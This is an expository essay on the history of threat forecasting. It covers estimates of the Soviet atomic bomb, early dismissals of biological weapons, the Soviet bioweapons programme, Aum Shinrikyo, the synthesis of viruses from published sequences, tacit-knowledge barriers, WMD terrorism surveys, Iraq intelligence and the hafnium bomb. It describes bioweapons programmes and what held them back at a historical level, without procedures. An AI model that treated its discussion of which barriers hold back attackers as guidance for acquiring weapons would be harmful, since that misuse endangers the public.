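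The corrected figure was far too low because Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, 77 times as much. If the old assumption was one ton, it was about 22 times too high, so the correction was proportionally further from the truth. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), nevertheless calls the analysis fundamentally sound. The memorandum's conclusion held because an aircraft can carry a bomb containing 46 kilograms of uranium and a rich country can separate that much. It is impossible to know whether the British government would have been as interested in a bomb that needed 77 times as much uranium-235.

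The memorandum went to Tizard, who had thought a bomb impossible. He asked Thomson to set up a committee, and British uranium research, which had nearly ended, revived. The committee reported in the summer of 1941 and sent its findings to the United States. Ord writes that Lyman Briggs, who headed the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, who had not considered a fast-neutron bomb in two years of work. The scientists learned of the report only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. So the American assessment changed about eighteen months after Frisch and Peierls had found the error.

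### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

After Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, American officials wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would take to build one. This should have been an easier question, since it involved one country and a technology the United States had already mastered. The table compares some of the estimates with the date of the first Soviet test, 29 August 1949.

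| Date of estimate | Who | Estimate | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | Perhaps six years | 2 years late |
| November 1945 | General Leslie Groves | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years late |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps two years | Nearly 2 years early |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Five years | About 2 years late |
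| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group, soon to become the CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 | Months to 4 years late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years late |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | Over a year late |

Most of these estimates come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, which notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give later and less accurate dates for the first Soviet bomb. Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bombs, and knew more about it than anyone. He also knew that the United States and its allies had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. The physicists tended to judge by the science, which they knew their Soviet colleagues could do.

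Groves had asked American industrialists for their opinions. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting in June 1945 at which the president of DuPont said the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide said it would need at least ten years to build a plant for separating uranium by gas diffusion. Houghton attributes these estimates to mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not require a gas diffusion plant, and DuPont's estimate for the plutonium route was close.

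Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves saw were real and did slow the Soviet project. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished country to pay for it, and he seems to have ignored espionage too. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, estimates that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. Without it, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it. This makes their estimates look better, but partly by luck, since they underestimated the practical difficulties and did not account for espionage.

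The CIA's analysts had evidence that could have corrected their assessment of the Soviet atomic program. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes reports in 1947 that a factory in eastern Germany was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium for the Soviet Union, when total US production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was in refining uranium. The analysts inferred that the Soviet Union was planning two large plutonium reactors, but rejected that conclusion because a project of that size would need more uranium than they thought the country had. Their uranium figures came from prewar geological surveys, which had missed deposits that Soviet miners were already working.

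In June 1947 the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. They assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, and that it would take the same 31 months to get from there to its first test. The Soviet test came four months before the analysts' earliest date.

In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA's director told President Truman that new information showed previous estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. The agency raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could have by 1955 but left the date of the first one at mid-1953. A presumed shortage of uranium had been a main reason for expecting a late date, so the agency should have moved the date earlier as well. Steury observes that the agency's estimates became more precise and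 less accurate as the analysts worked on them.

In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test over the North Pacific. Officials made this last revision to their estimate because they had new information about the Soviet Union, since the technology was already four years old. The information spread slowly even inside the government. Burr found a CIA paper dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

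At a congressional hearing that October, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", while Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter could point to the earliest date in the agency's estimate, but its critics, who could point to the most probable date, had the better case. Steury reports that in December 1947 the agency had been almost certain that there would be no bomb before 1951, and its July 1948 memorandum called a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Like Fermi, though, the agency did not say what probability it meant by "remote". Forecasters were also often unclear about what they were predicting. Gordin finds that people said "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, often without specifying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

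### What Rutherford's mistake is evidence for

In his book *The Precipice*, Ord used Rutherford and Fermi to argue that eminent scientists' confident dismissals have a poor track record. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same examples. In a reply titled *Failures in technology forecasting?*, the blogger MichaelA agreed that such dismissals are unsafe to rely on but argued that these cases are weaker evidence than they look.

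Rutherford's pessimism would probably have looked wrong by 1939 even if Szilard had never heard of it. Szilard's idea was useless without fission, which two chemists in Berlin discovered without his help, and others then quickly thought of the chain reaction for themselves. One objection is that Rutherford's remark helped to provoke Szilard, so it is less surprising that someone soon proved Rutherford wrong. This overstates the remark's influence, and a commenter answered that such influence only makes technology harder to predict, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his own words.

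Rutherford may instead have been deliberately hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. His private hint to Hankey fits this, though Badash and colleagues could not tell whether it was more than idle talk. If he was hiding it, his public remark is evidence about his candour rather than his foresight, but it still misled anyone who relied on it.

MichaelA's objection about numbers is much harder to answer. People who look for experts' mistakes will find a few whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time, so a handful of famous failures is almost no evidence of how often experts fail. Adding the CIA's estimates does not solve this, because they are also well known for being wrong.

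Rutherford's figures showed that accelerators would not produce useful energy, but they could not rule out the discovery of a different reaction. He left that possibility open by limiting his claim to present means and present knowledge. Newspapers dropped this qualification, and the *New York Herald Tribune* ran a headline calling an atom-powered world "absurd". Sheldon recognized this limit of the evidence at the time and pointed it out in the same newspaper story.

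## Biological weapons before AI: dismissals, discoveries and real barriers

In 1933, before Rutherford's moonshine speech that year, Major Leon Fox made a similar judgement about biological weapons, which use microbes or the poisons they produce to cause disease. Fox, a doctor, ran the medical section of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service. He dismissed bacterial warfare as one of the "scare-heads" of the Sunday newspapers and wrote that "practically insurmountable technical difficulties" stood in its way at the time.

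### Fox and the wartime review

George Merck, the drug company president who ran the American programme that later proved Fox wrong, summarised Fox's reasons in *A Report to The Secretary of War*. According to Merck, Fox thought that nobody could produce microbes in bulk or store them without their losing the power to cause disease, which made the weapons more theoretical than practical. Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, give a different reason, that modern sanitation had removed the danger. The two reasons are compatible, since one is about making a weapon and the other is about how far a disease would spread afterwards. But sanitation offers less protection if a weapon infects its victims directly. An extract from Merck's 1944 history, reproduced in the Oxford collection CSlide, shows that Fox also made exceptions for one bacterium,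 which he thought close to ideal as a weapon, and one toxin, which he thought feasible.

The paper reached a wide military audience. *Biological Warfare* (2011), a bibliography from the U.S. Army Military History Institute, lists it in four service journals in early 1933. The government then sold it as a five-cent pamphlet, Fox's *Bacterial warfare, use of biologic agents in warfare* (1935).

Japan was already working on biological weapons when Fox wrote. From 1937 it ran a large programme at Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, where researchers experimented on prisoners, and from 1940 its forces spread plague in Chinese cities. Another American army doctor, James Simmons, warned in 1937 that an enemy might drop infected insects on the United States, but his warning reached the War Department only informally. In 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo.

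American officials reversed their assessment in about two years. In 1940 most of the scientists at a government meeting still thought that biological warfare was not a significant threat to the country. In October 1941 Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The Academy formed a secret committee, the War Bureau of Consultants, which reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible". President Roosevelt approved a biological warfare programme that May. CSlide's *Leon A. Fox* records that *The Military Surgeon*, a journal read by army doctors, reprinted Fox's paper dismissing the threat in the same month.

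New science explains little of this reversal. *The Role of Scientific Discovery in the Establishment of the First Biological Weapons Programmes* (Davison, 2005) lists the discovery of the microbes behind nine diseases, all between 1876 and 1912. Industry had become better at growing microbes in bulk, which did bear on Fox's objection about production. *Biological Warfare* (Christopher, Cieslak and colleagues) counts this among the advances that made modern biological weapons possible. But Merck mentions no experiment between 1933 and 1942 that answered the objection. The Army's 1941 survey of the literature found more than 200 papers, mainly speculation, and Merck described the field as "purely theoretical" when the programme began.

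The intelligence was newer but poor. Merck conceded that the evidence about secret foreign research rested largely on rumour. In 1934, for example, the British journalist Wickham Steed published what he said were German military papers about experiments in the London and Paris underground railways. Germany denied the claim, and nobody established that the papers were genuine. The best evidence concerned German agents who had infected horses and cattle bound for the Allies in 1915, but it was much older than Fox's paper.

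The biggest change was in the standard of proof. Fox had asked whether biological weapons would work. The committee argued that their value would remain debatable until experience settled it, and that until then it was wise to assume a nation at war would use any method that seemed to offer an advantage. That argument is a good reason to start research, but it is not evidence that the weapons would work.

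The committee was right about feasibility, but the Americans, like their allies, overrated Germany's programme and underrated Japan's. *Offensive Capability and Potential Usage* (Chagares, 2022) reports the political scientist Barton Bernstein's argument that a mistaken belief about Germany drove the American programme, which employed about 4,000 people and cost over $40 million. *The Tyranny of Experts* (Nordmann, 2008), a study of six countries, concludes that misperception, rather than any real military threat, caused biological weapons programmes to spread. That fits the American fear of Germany, but Japan's programme was a real threat. Merck's report still stated that no military power had used biological weapons for anything larger than sabotage, although *The Military Surgeon* had carried an item on Japanese attempts in China in August 1942.

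Fox called the obstacles to biological weapons practically insurmountable, and how long that claim held depends on what counts as practical. Japan attacked Chinese cities with biological weapons seven years after he published. Chagares argues that the United States had an offensive capability by the end of the war, 12 years after the paper. Franz and colleagues date the first limited American capability, a bomb against crops, to the early 1950s, and write that by the 1960s scientists had clearly established that biological weapons could be effective on the battlefield. The obstacles Fox described took thousands of people years of work, but he was wrong to call them practically insurmountable, because a government with enough money and time could overcome them.

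### What the West believed about the Soviet Union

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Many Western officials assumed that Soviet generals, like their own, saw little use for these weapons.

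Soviet officials made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, who became a senior manager in the Soviet programme, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The Soviet government greatly expanded its own programme soon after signing the convention. It put much of the research in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also worked on medicines and vaccines.

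Some Americans suspected this early on. In 1975 a newspaper reported that satellites had photographed facilities that might violate the treaty. But the photographs could not show whether the facilities were growing microbes for vaccines or for weapons, and analysts had very few sources who could tell them.

The best clue came in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology facility. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the facility had accidentally released the bacteria into the air.

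Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government to give up biological weapons, spent years investigating the Soviet explanation. In 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented their account in the United States, he judged it plausible and consistent with what was known about the disease. This was defensible on the evidence he had, since people do catch anthrax from infected meat and the disease was common among animals in the region. An outsider could not tell the two explanations apart without knowing where the victims had been and whether the infection had begun in the lungs or the gut. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue samples and notes.

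In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. They talked to families, copied dates from gravestones and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip from the military facility to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died further south along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have produced this pattern. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues concluded that the facility had released the bacteria, which contradicted Meselson's earlier judgement. The samples that Abramova and Grinberg had saved also pointed to infection through the lungs.

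By then, Western governments had learned about the wider programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. They described a network of dozens of sites with tens of thousands of employees. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued its offensive programme after signing the convention. Some of Alibek's claims about the most advanced weapons remain disputed, but in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) used many other interviews and documents to confirm that the programme was enormous.

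Christopher Davis, one of the British intelligence officers who questioned Pasechnik, later blamed the failure on "nuclear blindness", a preoccupation with nuclear weapons that left analysts little attention for biological ones. His diagnosis is plausible, though he had taken part in the dispute he was judging. American scientists had shown in the 1960s that biological weapons were feasible, so the false reassurance was about what the Soviet government wanted and was willing to hide. Correcting it required new information about that government.

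### Aum Shinrikyo

A state can use its borders and security service to hide a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, hid a much smaller one in a democracy. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police then found that the sect had also been trying to make biological weapons since about 1990 and had attempted several attacks with them. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone.

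Japanese authorities had missed several chances to discover the sect's weapons. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, and officials took samples, but scientists found out only years later that the sect had been releasing bacteria. In June 1994 the sect killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and the police suspected a local resident whose wife had been poisoned. A US Senate inquiry in late 1995 found that American agencies had paid the sect almost no attention before the subway attack, although it had bought equipment in the United States. Any count of terrorist groups that have pursued biological weapons is therefore a minimum, and Aum might be missing from the count if it had never used sarin.

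The sect's failure is the more reassuring half of the case. It failed despite having ample money, trained scientists, its own buildings and several years without serious police interference. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues used interviews with imprisoned members to examine why the sect's chemical programme had killed people when its biological one had not. They attributed much of the chemical programme's success to a capable chemist, and thought the sect's biologists were less skilled. They also found that its leaders managed the work badly and kept switching from one weapon to another.

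One failure is still weak evidence about the next group. Suppose a reader thinks such a group is equally likely to have a 50% or a 10% chance of success. Failure is 1.8 times as likely if the chance is 10%, so after Aum's failure the reader should assign a probability of about 64% to the lower chance. The sect's repeated attempts add less evidence than independent attempts would, because the same people made them and probably repeated the same weaknesses. Danzig and colleagues compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which several harmless pulls of the trigger do not show that the gun is empty.

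An official writing a reassuring assessment in 1990 could easily have claimed both that no private group would try to kill thousands of people with disease and that any group that tried would probably fail. The first claim would have been wrong, because Aum did try, but the second would have been right about Aum's biological weapons.

### Viruses made from published sequences

Aum had to obtain its microbes from somewhere, and control over existing stocks was one of the main safeguards against biological weapons. In 2002 Cello, Paul and Wimmer, at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, showed the limit of this safeguard by building an infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Virologists had long expected this to be possible in principle, but many people outside the field had assumed that a virus that nobody could find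 in nature or in a freezer was gone for good.

Commentators then offered reassurance about larger viruses. Smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it in the wild, worried people most. Its sequence is about 25 times as long as that of poliovirus, and in 2002 commentators widely said that this put it far beyond the reach of the same approach, which was true of the methods that existed then.

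Laboratories then made viruses with longer genomes. In 2005 American government scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, after colleagues recovered its sequence from preserved remains. In 2016 a team at the University of Alberta told a World Health Organization committee that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a slightly longer sequence, and the news became public in 2017. The team said it wanted a safer vaccine. Horsepox is not known to harm people, but its synthesis left little doubt that a laboratory could also recreate smallpox.

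The reassurance about large viruses had therefore lasted about 14 years, though some assessors had dropped it before the demonstration. In 2015 an advisory group to the World Health Organization looked at how fast DNA synthesis was improving and concluded that the risk of smallpox returning could never be removed entirely, because somebody could now recreate the virus. The demonstration a year or two later showed that the group had read the trend correctly.

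All of these successes came from expert laboratories, so they are limited evidence of what anyone else could do. David Evans, who led the Alberta team, had studied this family of viruses for decades. In 2003 another American team took about two weeks to make a small virus that infects bacteria, whereas the poliovirus project had taken around three years. Many people took this as a sign that the work was becoming easy. But the team included Hamilton Smith, a Nobel laureate with a lifetime of laboratory experience, so its speed was weak evidence of how quickly a beginner could work.

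### Know-how and organisation

Skill of this kind is hard to pass on in writing. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with such contact.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the same is true of biological weapons, and that living material makes the problem worse because it behaves less predictably than machinery. She interviewed former weapons scientists and compared the American and Soviet programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum. In her account, the knowledge needed for a weapon belongs to teams rather than individuals. It builds up over years of shared work, and much of it is lost when the team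 breaks up. Managers can therefore ruin a well-funded programme by moving people around, setting impossible deadlines or keeping colleagues from talking to each other.

Secrecy makes it harder for a weapons programme to share and acquire expertise. A hidden programme divides its staff into groups that know little about each other's work, and it can't easily hire outsiders or ask them for advice. The Soviet programme had this problem despite its size. When it set up production at a new site in Kazakhstan, written instructions from an older site were not enough, and the work still took years after experienced staff had moved there. A small group with only a stolen document would probably do much worse.

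In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argued that American intelligence analysts counted equipment, materials and published papers but neglected the people who would have to make them work. She interviewed scientists involved in the poliovirus synthesis and found that it had relied on skills the laboratory had built up over many years. The published paper could not fully convey those skills, so analysts who read only the paper thought anyone might be able to repeat the work.

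The historical record mostly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel, but we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge. There have been only a handful of programmes, and the unsuccessful ones usually had several problems at once. Aum had inexperienced biologists, erratic leaders and only a few years. Iraq worked under the pressure of war and then of inspections. Either better management or better bench skill alone might have rescued some of these programmes.

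These barriers can also fall. Companies now sell kits and services for tasks that once took a researcher months to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel reply that when a kit fails, the user still needs experience to find out why. That is often true, but it depends on the task, and a study of Soviet factories in the 1980s cannot show whether it holds for a commercial service in the 2020s. Brent and McKelvey go further and dispute that tacit knowledge is still the obstacle these histories describe, now that AI models can guide a user.

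The evidence for tacit knowledge therefore supports some reassuring assessments more than others. It most strongly supports the view that a group of newcomers, however rich, would struggle to build a biological weapon capable of killing thousands. It also supports those who doubted in 2002 that the poliovirus paper had put such weapons within everyone's reach. It partly supports Fox's reasons, since production and storage were hard problems, but not his conclusion, because governments could hire experts and keep them together until those problems were solved. It does not support the Western officials who doubted that the Soviet Union had a large programme, because the Soviet Union had plenty of experienced people and the officials had misjudged its intentions.

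The barrier does not protect against smaller attacks either. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack became known a year later, after the group's leaders had fallen out.

The need for specialist skill protects least against somebody who already has it. In 2001 an attacker posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax for many years at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, one experienced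 scientist killed people with anthrax, which Aum's scientists had failed to do with far more money.

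## Threats that were overestimated

After the anthrax letters of 2001, many American officials expected much worse attacks. Over the next few years, experts forecast attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, giving dates and probabilities. Those dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Attacks expected by 2013 or 2015

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons and got 85 replies. The table lists their ten-year forecasts from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), with the Brier score for each median forecast if the attack did not happen.

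| Event somewhere in the world within ten years | Median | Average | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | 0.040 |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% | 0.040 |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% | 0.023 |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% | 0.160 |

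*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks happened. That is debatable for chemical attacks. Insurgents in Iraq killed dozens of people with chlorine truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions, not the gas, caused most of the deaths. The sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 killed hundreds, but the United States and others blamed the Syrian government, not terrorists.

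If none of the four attacks happened, the experts' median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.066, worse than the 0.0025 for someone who gave each attack a 5% chance. The experts look too pessimistic, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Lugar put the combined chance of at least one such attack within ten years at up to 70%. At 70%, the chance of no attack was 30%, compared with 90% for a sceptic who put the combined chance at 10%. A decade without an attack is three times as probable on the sceptic's view, so a reader who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the sceptic's a 75% chance.

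Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, but four related questions are too few to support so harsh a verdict. As an illustration, they combined the experts' answers with the absence of a nuclear attack, which lowered the average ten-year estimate only from 29.2% to 23.2%. An expert who gives an attack a 25% chance expects it not to happen, so its absence would not by itself invalidate the survey's five-year estimates, although a writer for the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for them to be valid.

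Four experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100% and were wrong. Others may not have had a real estimate. About 16% of answers to the same question fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each of the neighbouring ranges, and Booker and colleagues suspect that many people simply wrote 50%.

The experts' forecasts of new nuclear states were more clearly too high. The median forecast was four more countries with nuclear weapons within ten years and six within twenty. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but no other new nuclear state had emerged by 2025. Only eight of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question had expected fewer than two.

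Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He had chosen experts whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to the problem. Most people who used the numbers ignored this caveat. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, and only 14 of them openly criticised its methods or results.

A more famous forecast came in December 2008, when the WMD Commission, set up by Congress, wrote in *World at Risk* that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) lists four grounds: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, al-Qaeda had the reach and organisation to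 use them, and the necessary materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons for concern, but they don't establish a probability above 50%. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticised the commission for never explaining how it reached that estimate.

Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as an attack. The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* describes the predicted attack as a successful nuclear or biological one. But Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the prediction depended on a government estimate that could count a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. In 2013 people mailed letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and others, and nobody died. So the forecast failed even under the looser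 definition, unless an attack that harms nobody counts.

Because of the word "unless", the forecast would also not count as a miss if the world had acted decisively. In January 2010, however, the WMD Commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had continued to grow. So by the commission's own account, at least in the first year, the government had not done what was needed about the weapon the commission thought most likely. If the world never acted decisively, the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.25. That is still a single miss on an event that the commission may have thought only slightly more likely than not.

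### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

Both forecasts concerned what somebody might do. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies claimed more boldly that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An earlier underestimate helps explain why they were so confident.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong. American air planners began the war with two nuclear targets. After the war, UN inspectors uncovered more than twenty sites involved in a secret weapons programme, according to the summary of the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993). Iraq had been enriching uranium partly by an electromagnetic method from the Manhattan Project that Western analysts thought nobody would still use. In 1995, after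 years of denials, Iraq also admitted that it had made biological weapons. Analysts now had good reason to think that Iraq was skilled at hiding weapons programmes and that their own ability to detect them was poor.

The new evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 was thin. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges but the Energy Department's specialists thought were for rockets. A defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, described mobile biological laboratories, but American intelligence officers had not questioned him. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to revive the programmes once sanctions ended.

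Two official inquiries linked the overestimate of Iraq's weapons to the earlier underestimate. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts, shaken by what they had missed before 1991, were determined not to repeat the mistake. They had in effect reversed the burden of proof, looking for proof that Iraq had no weapons rather than evidence that it did. When they found little, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. The British inquiry under Lord Butler (2004) also found a tendency towards "over-reaction to previous errors", which led worst-case estimates to lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom.

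This reasoning makes an assessment impossible to correct, because it counts both finding weapons and finding none as confirmation. The US assessment was also out of date by early 2003. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites, including some suggested by Western intelligence, and had found no stockpiles. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons and thought such a search had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. Finding none should have lowered the analyst's confidence to 82%, or to 64% if the search had an 80% chance of finding them. Neither figure would have ruled out weapons, but the US assessment hardly changed.

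The inquiries blamed poor sources and careless checking as well as overcorrection, and a US Senate committee found in 2004 that analysts had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit a shared presumption. Silberman and Robb found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though they had no mandate to examine how politicians used those conclusions. Still, the sequence shows the danger of responding to a false reassurance by raising every later estimate. Analysts revised their estimates after 1991 because they had new information about Iraq. That information became outdated as Iraq dismantled its programmes, but analysts continued to apply a lower standard of proof to bad news.

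### The hafnium bomb

In 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, pointed a used dental X-ray machine at a sample of hafnium-178. The sample contained a nuclear isomer, a form whose nucleus holds extra energy and releases it slowly as gamma rays. Half of this isomer decays in 31 years. Collins and colleagues reported that the X-rays had sped up the decay by about 4%. If anyone could make the effect much stronger, a small amount of hafnium might release its energy in a burst. But the claimed effect was already about ten million times what nuclear physicists would have expected.

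The Pentagon was interested both in having such a weapon and in the risk that an adversary might build one first. *Scary Things That Don't Exist* (Weinberger, 2008) recounts that the Pentagon's 2002 list of militarily critical technologies supported the idea with the claim that less than six years had passed between the first scientific paper on fission and the use of the atomic bomb. The interval was actually more than six and a half years, but the bigger problem is that fission is an unrepresentative example. It is famous because it led to a weapon so quickly, and hundreds of other discoveries in physics led to none. Laboratories had also confirmed fission within weeks, while independent teams could not reproduce Collins's result.

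JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had by then called the experiment "poorly characterized and ill described" and suggested a decisive test with a much stronger source, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting results on a long-lived nuclear isomer of hafnium have wider implications*. A team from three national laboratories used an X-ray beam about 100,000 times as intense as Collins's and saw no triggered decay. In August 2001 it published an upper limit far below the reported effect, as the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* explains. This result appeared before the Pentagon published its analogy with fission. When Collins's group reported a new gamma-ray signal, Argonne National Laboratory found no trace of it at a level more than a hundred times lower.

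The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, acknowledged the criticism but ran a hafnium programme anyway, arguing that the possibility of "technological surprise" by a foreign adversary justified the work. Congress eventually stopped the funding. An error in the original claim led to the revised assessment, but it took years to affect spending.

Weinberger thinks a first look at hafnium was reasonable, but she objects that DARPA funded only experimenters who had taken part in the original work, when it could have paid an independent group to repeat the experiment. Her objection seems right. A small chance of a terrible weapon is a good reason to run a cheap test, but not to ignore the results. Even if the effect had been real, the cost of producing the isomer, which she puts at a billion dollars a gram, would have been a large practical obstacle.

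### Do armed forces exaggerate threats as they exaggerate weapons?

The hafnium programme grew out of hope as much as fear. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) examines why the US military so often expects too much of new weapons in the short term. The Navy, for instance, spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun that officials had called revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021.

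Lin gives psychological, cultural and organisational reasons why people overestimate new technologies. People demand much less evidence for a conclusion they want to be true, asking "Can I believe this?" instead of the "Must I believe this?" they ask about conclusions they dislike. The armed forces admire a "can-do" attitude, which makes doubt look like defeatism. Programme managers compete for money, so they would be foolish to advertise their problems. Lin admits that an outsider usually can't tell whether a manager is exaggerating on purpose or sincerely believes the story. He also describes cases of underestimation, such as early doubts about the satellite navigation system GPS.

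He writes about a military's own weapons, so his account must be applied to threats with some care. The part about competition for money carries over most easily. A service that wants a new missile benefits from a high estimate of the enemy's missile force, just as it benefits from an optimistic account of its own design. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s allows a rough test, because services with different interests saw much the same intelligence. In June 1961 the joint US estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Air Force, which controlled the American ones, thought there were about 120, while the Army and Navy, its rivals for funds, thought there were only a few. Satellite photographs soon brought the joint estimate down to between 10 and 25, and the Soviet Union probably had about four. The pattern fits self-interest, though the CIA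 also overestimated and was not competing for missile funds.

Wishful thinking can instead lead officials to underestimate an adversary. In the early 1970s the United States fitted missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and Lin writes that policymakers expected this advantage to last for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. American officials had underestimated the Soviets because they wanted their own weapon to be decisive. General Groves may have made a similar mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb.

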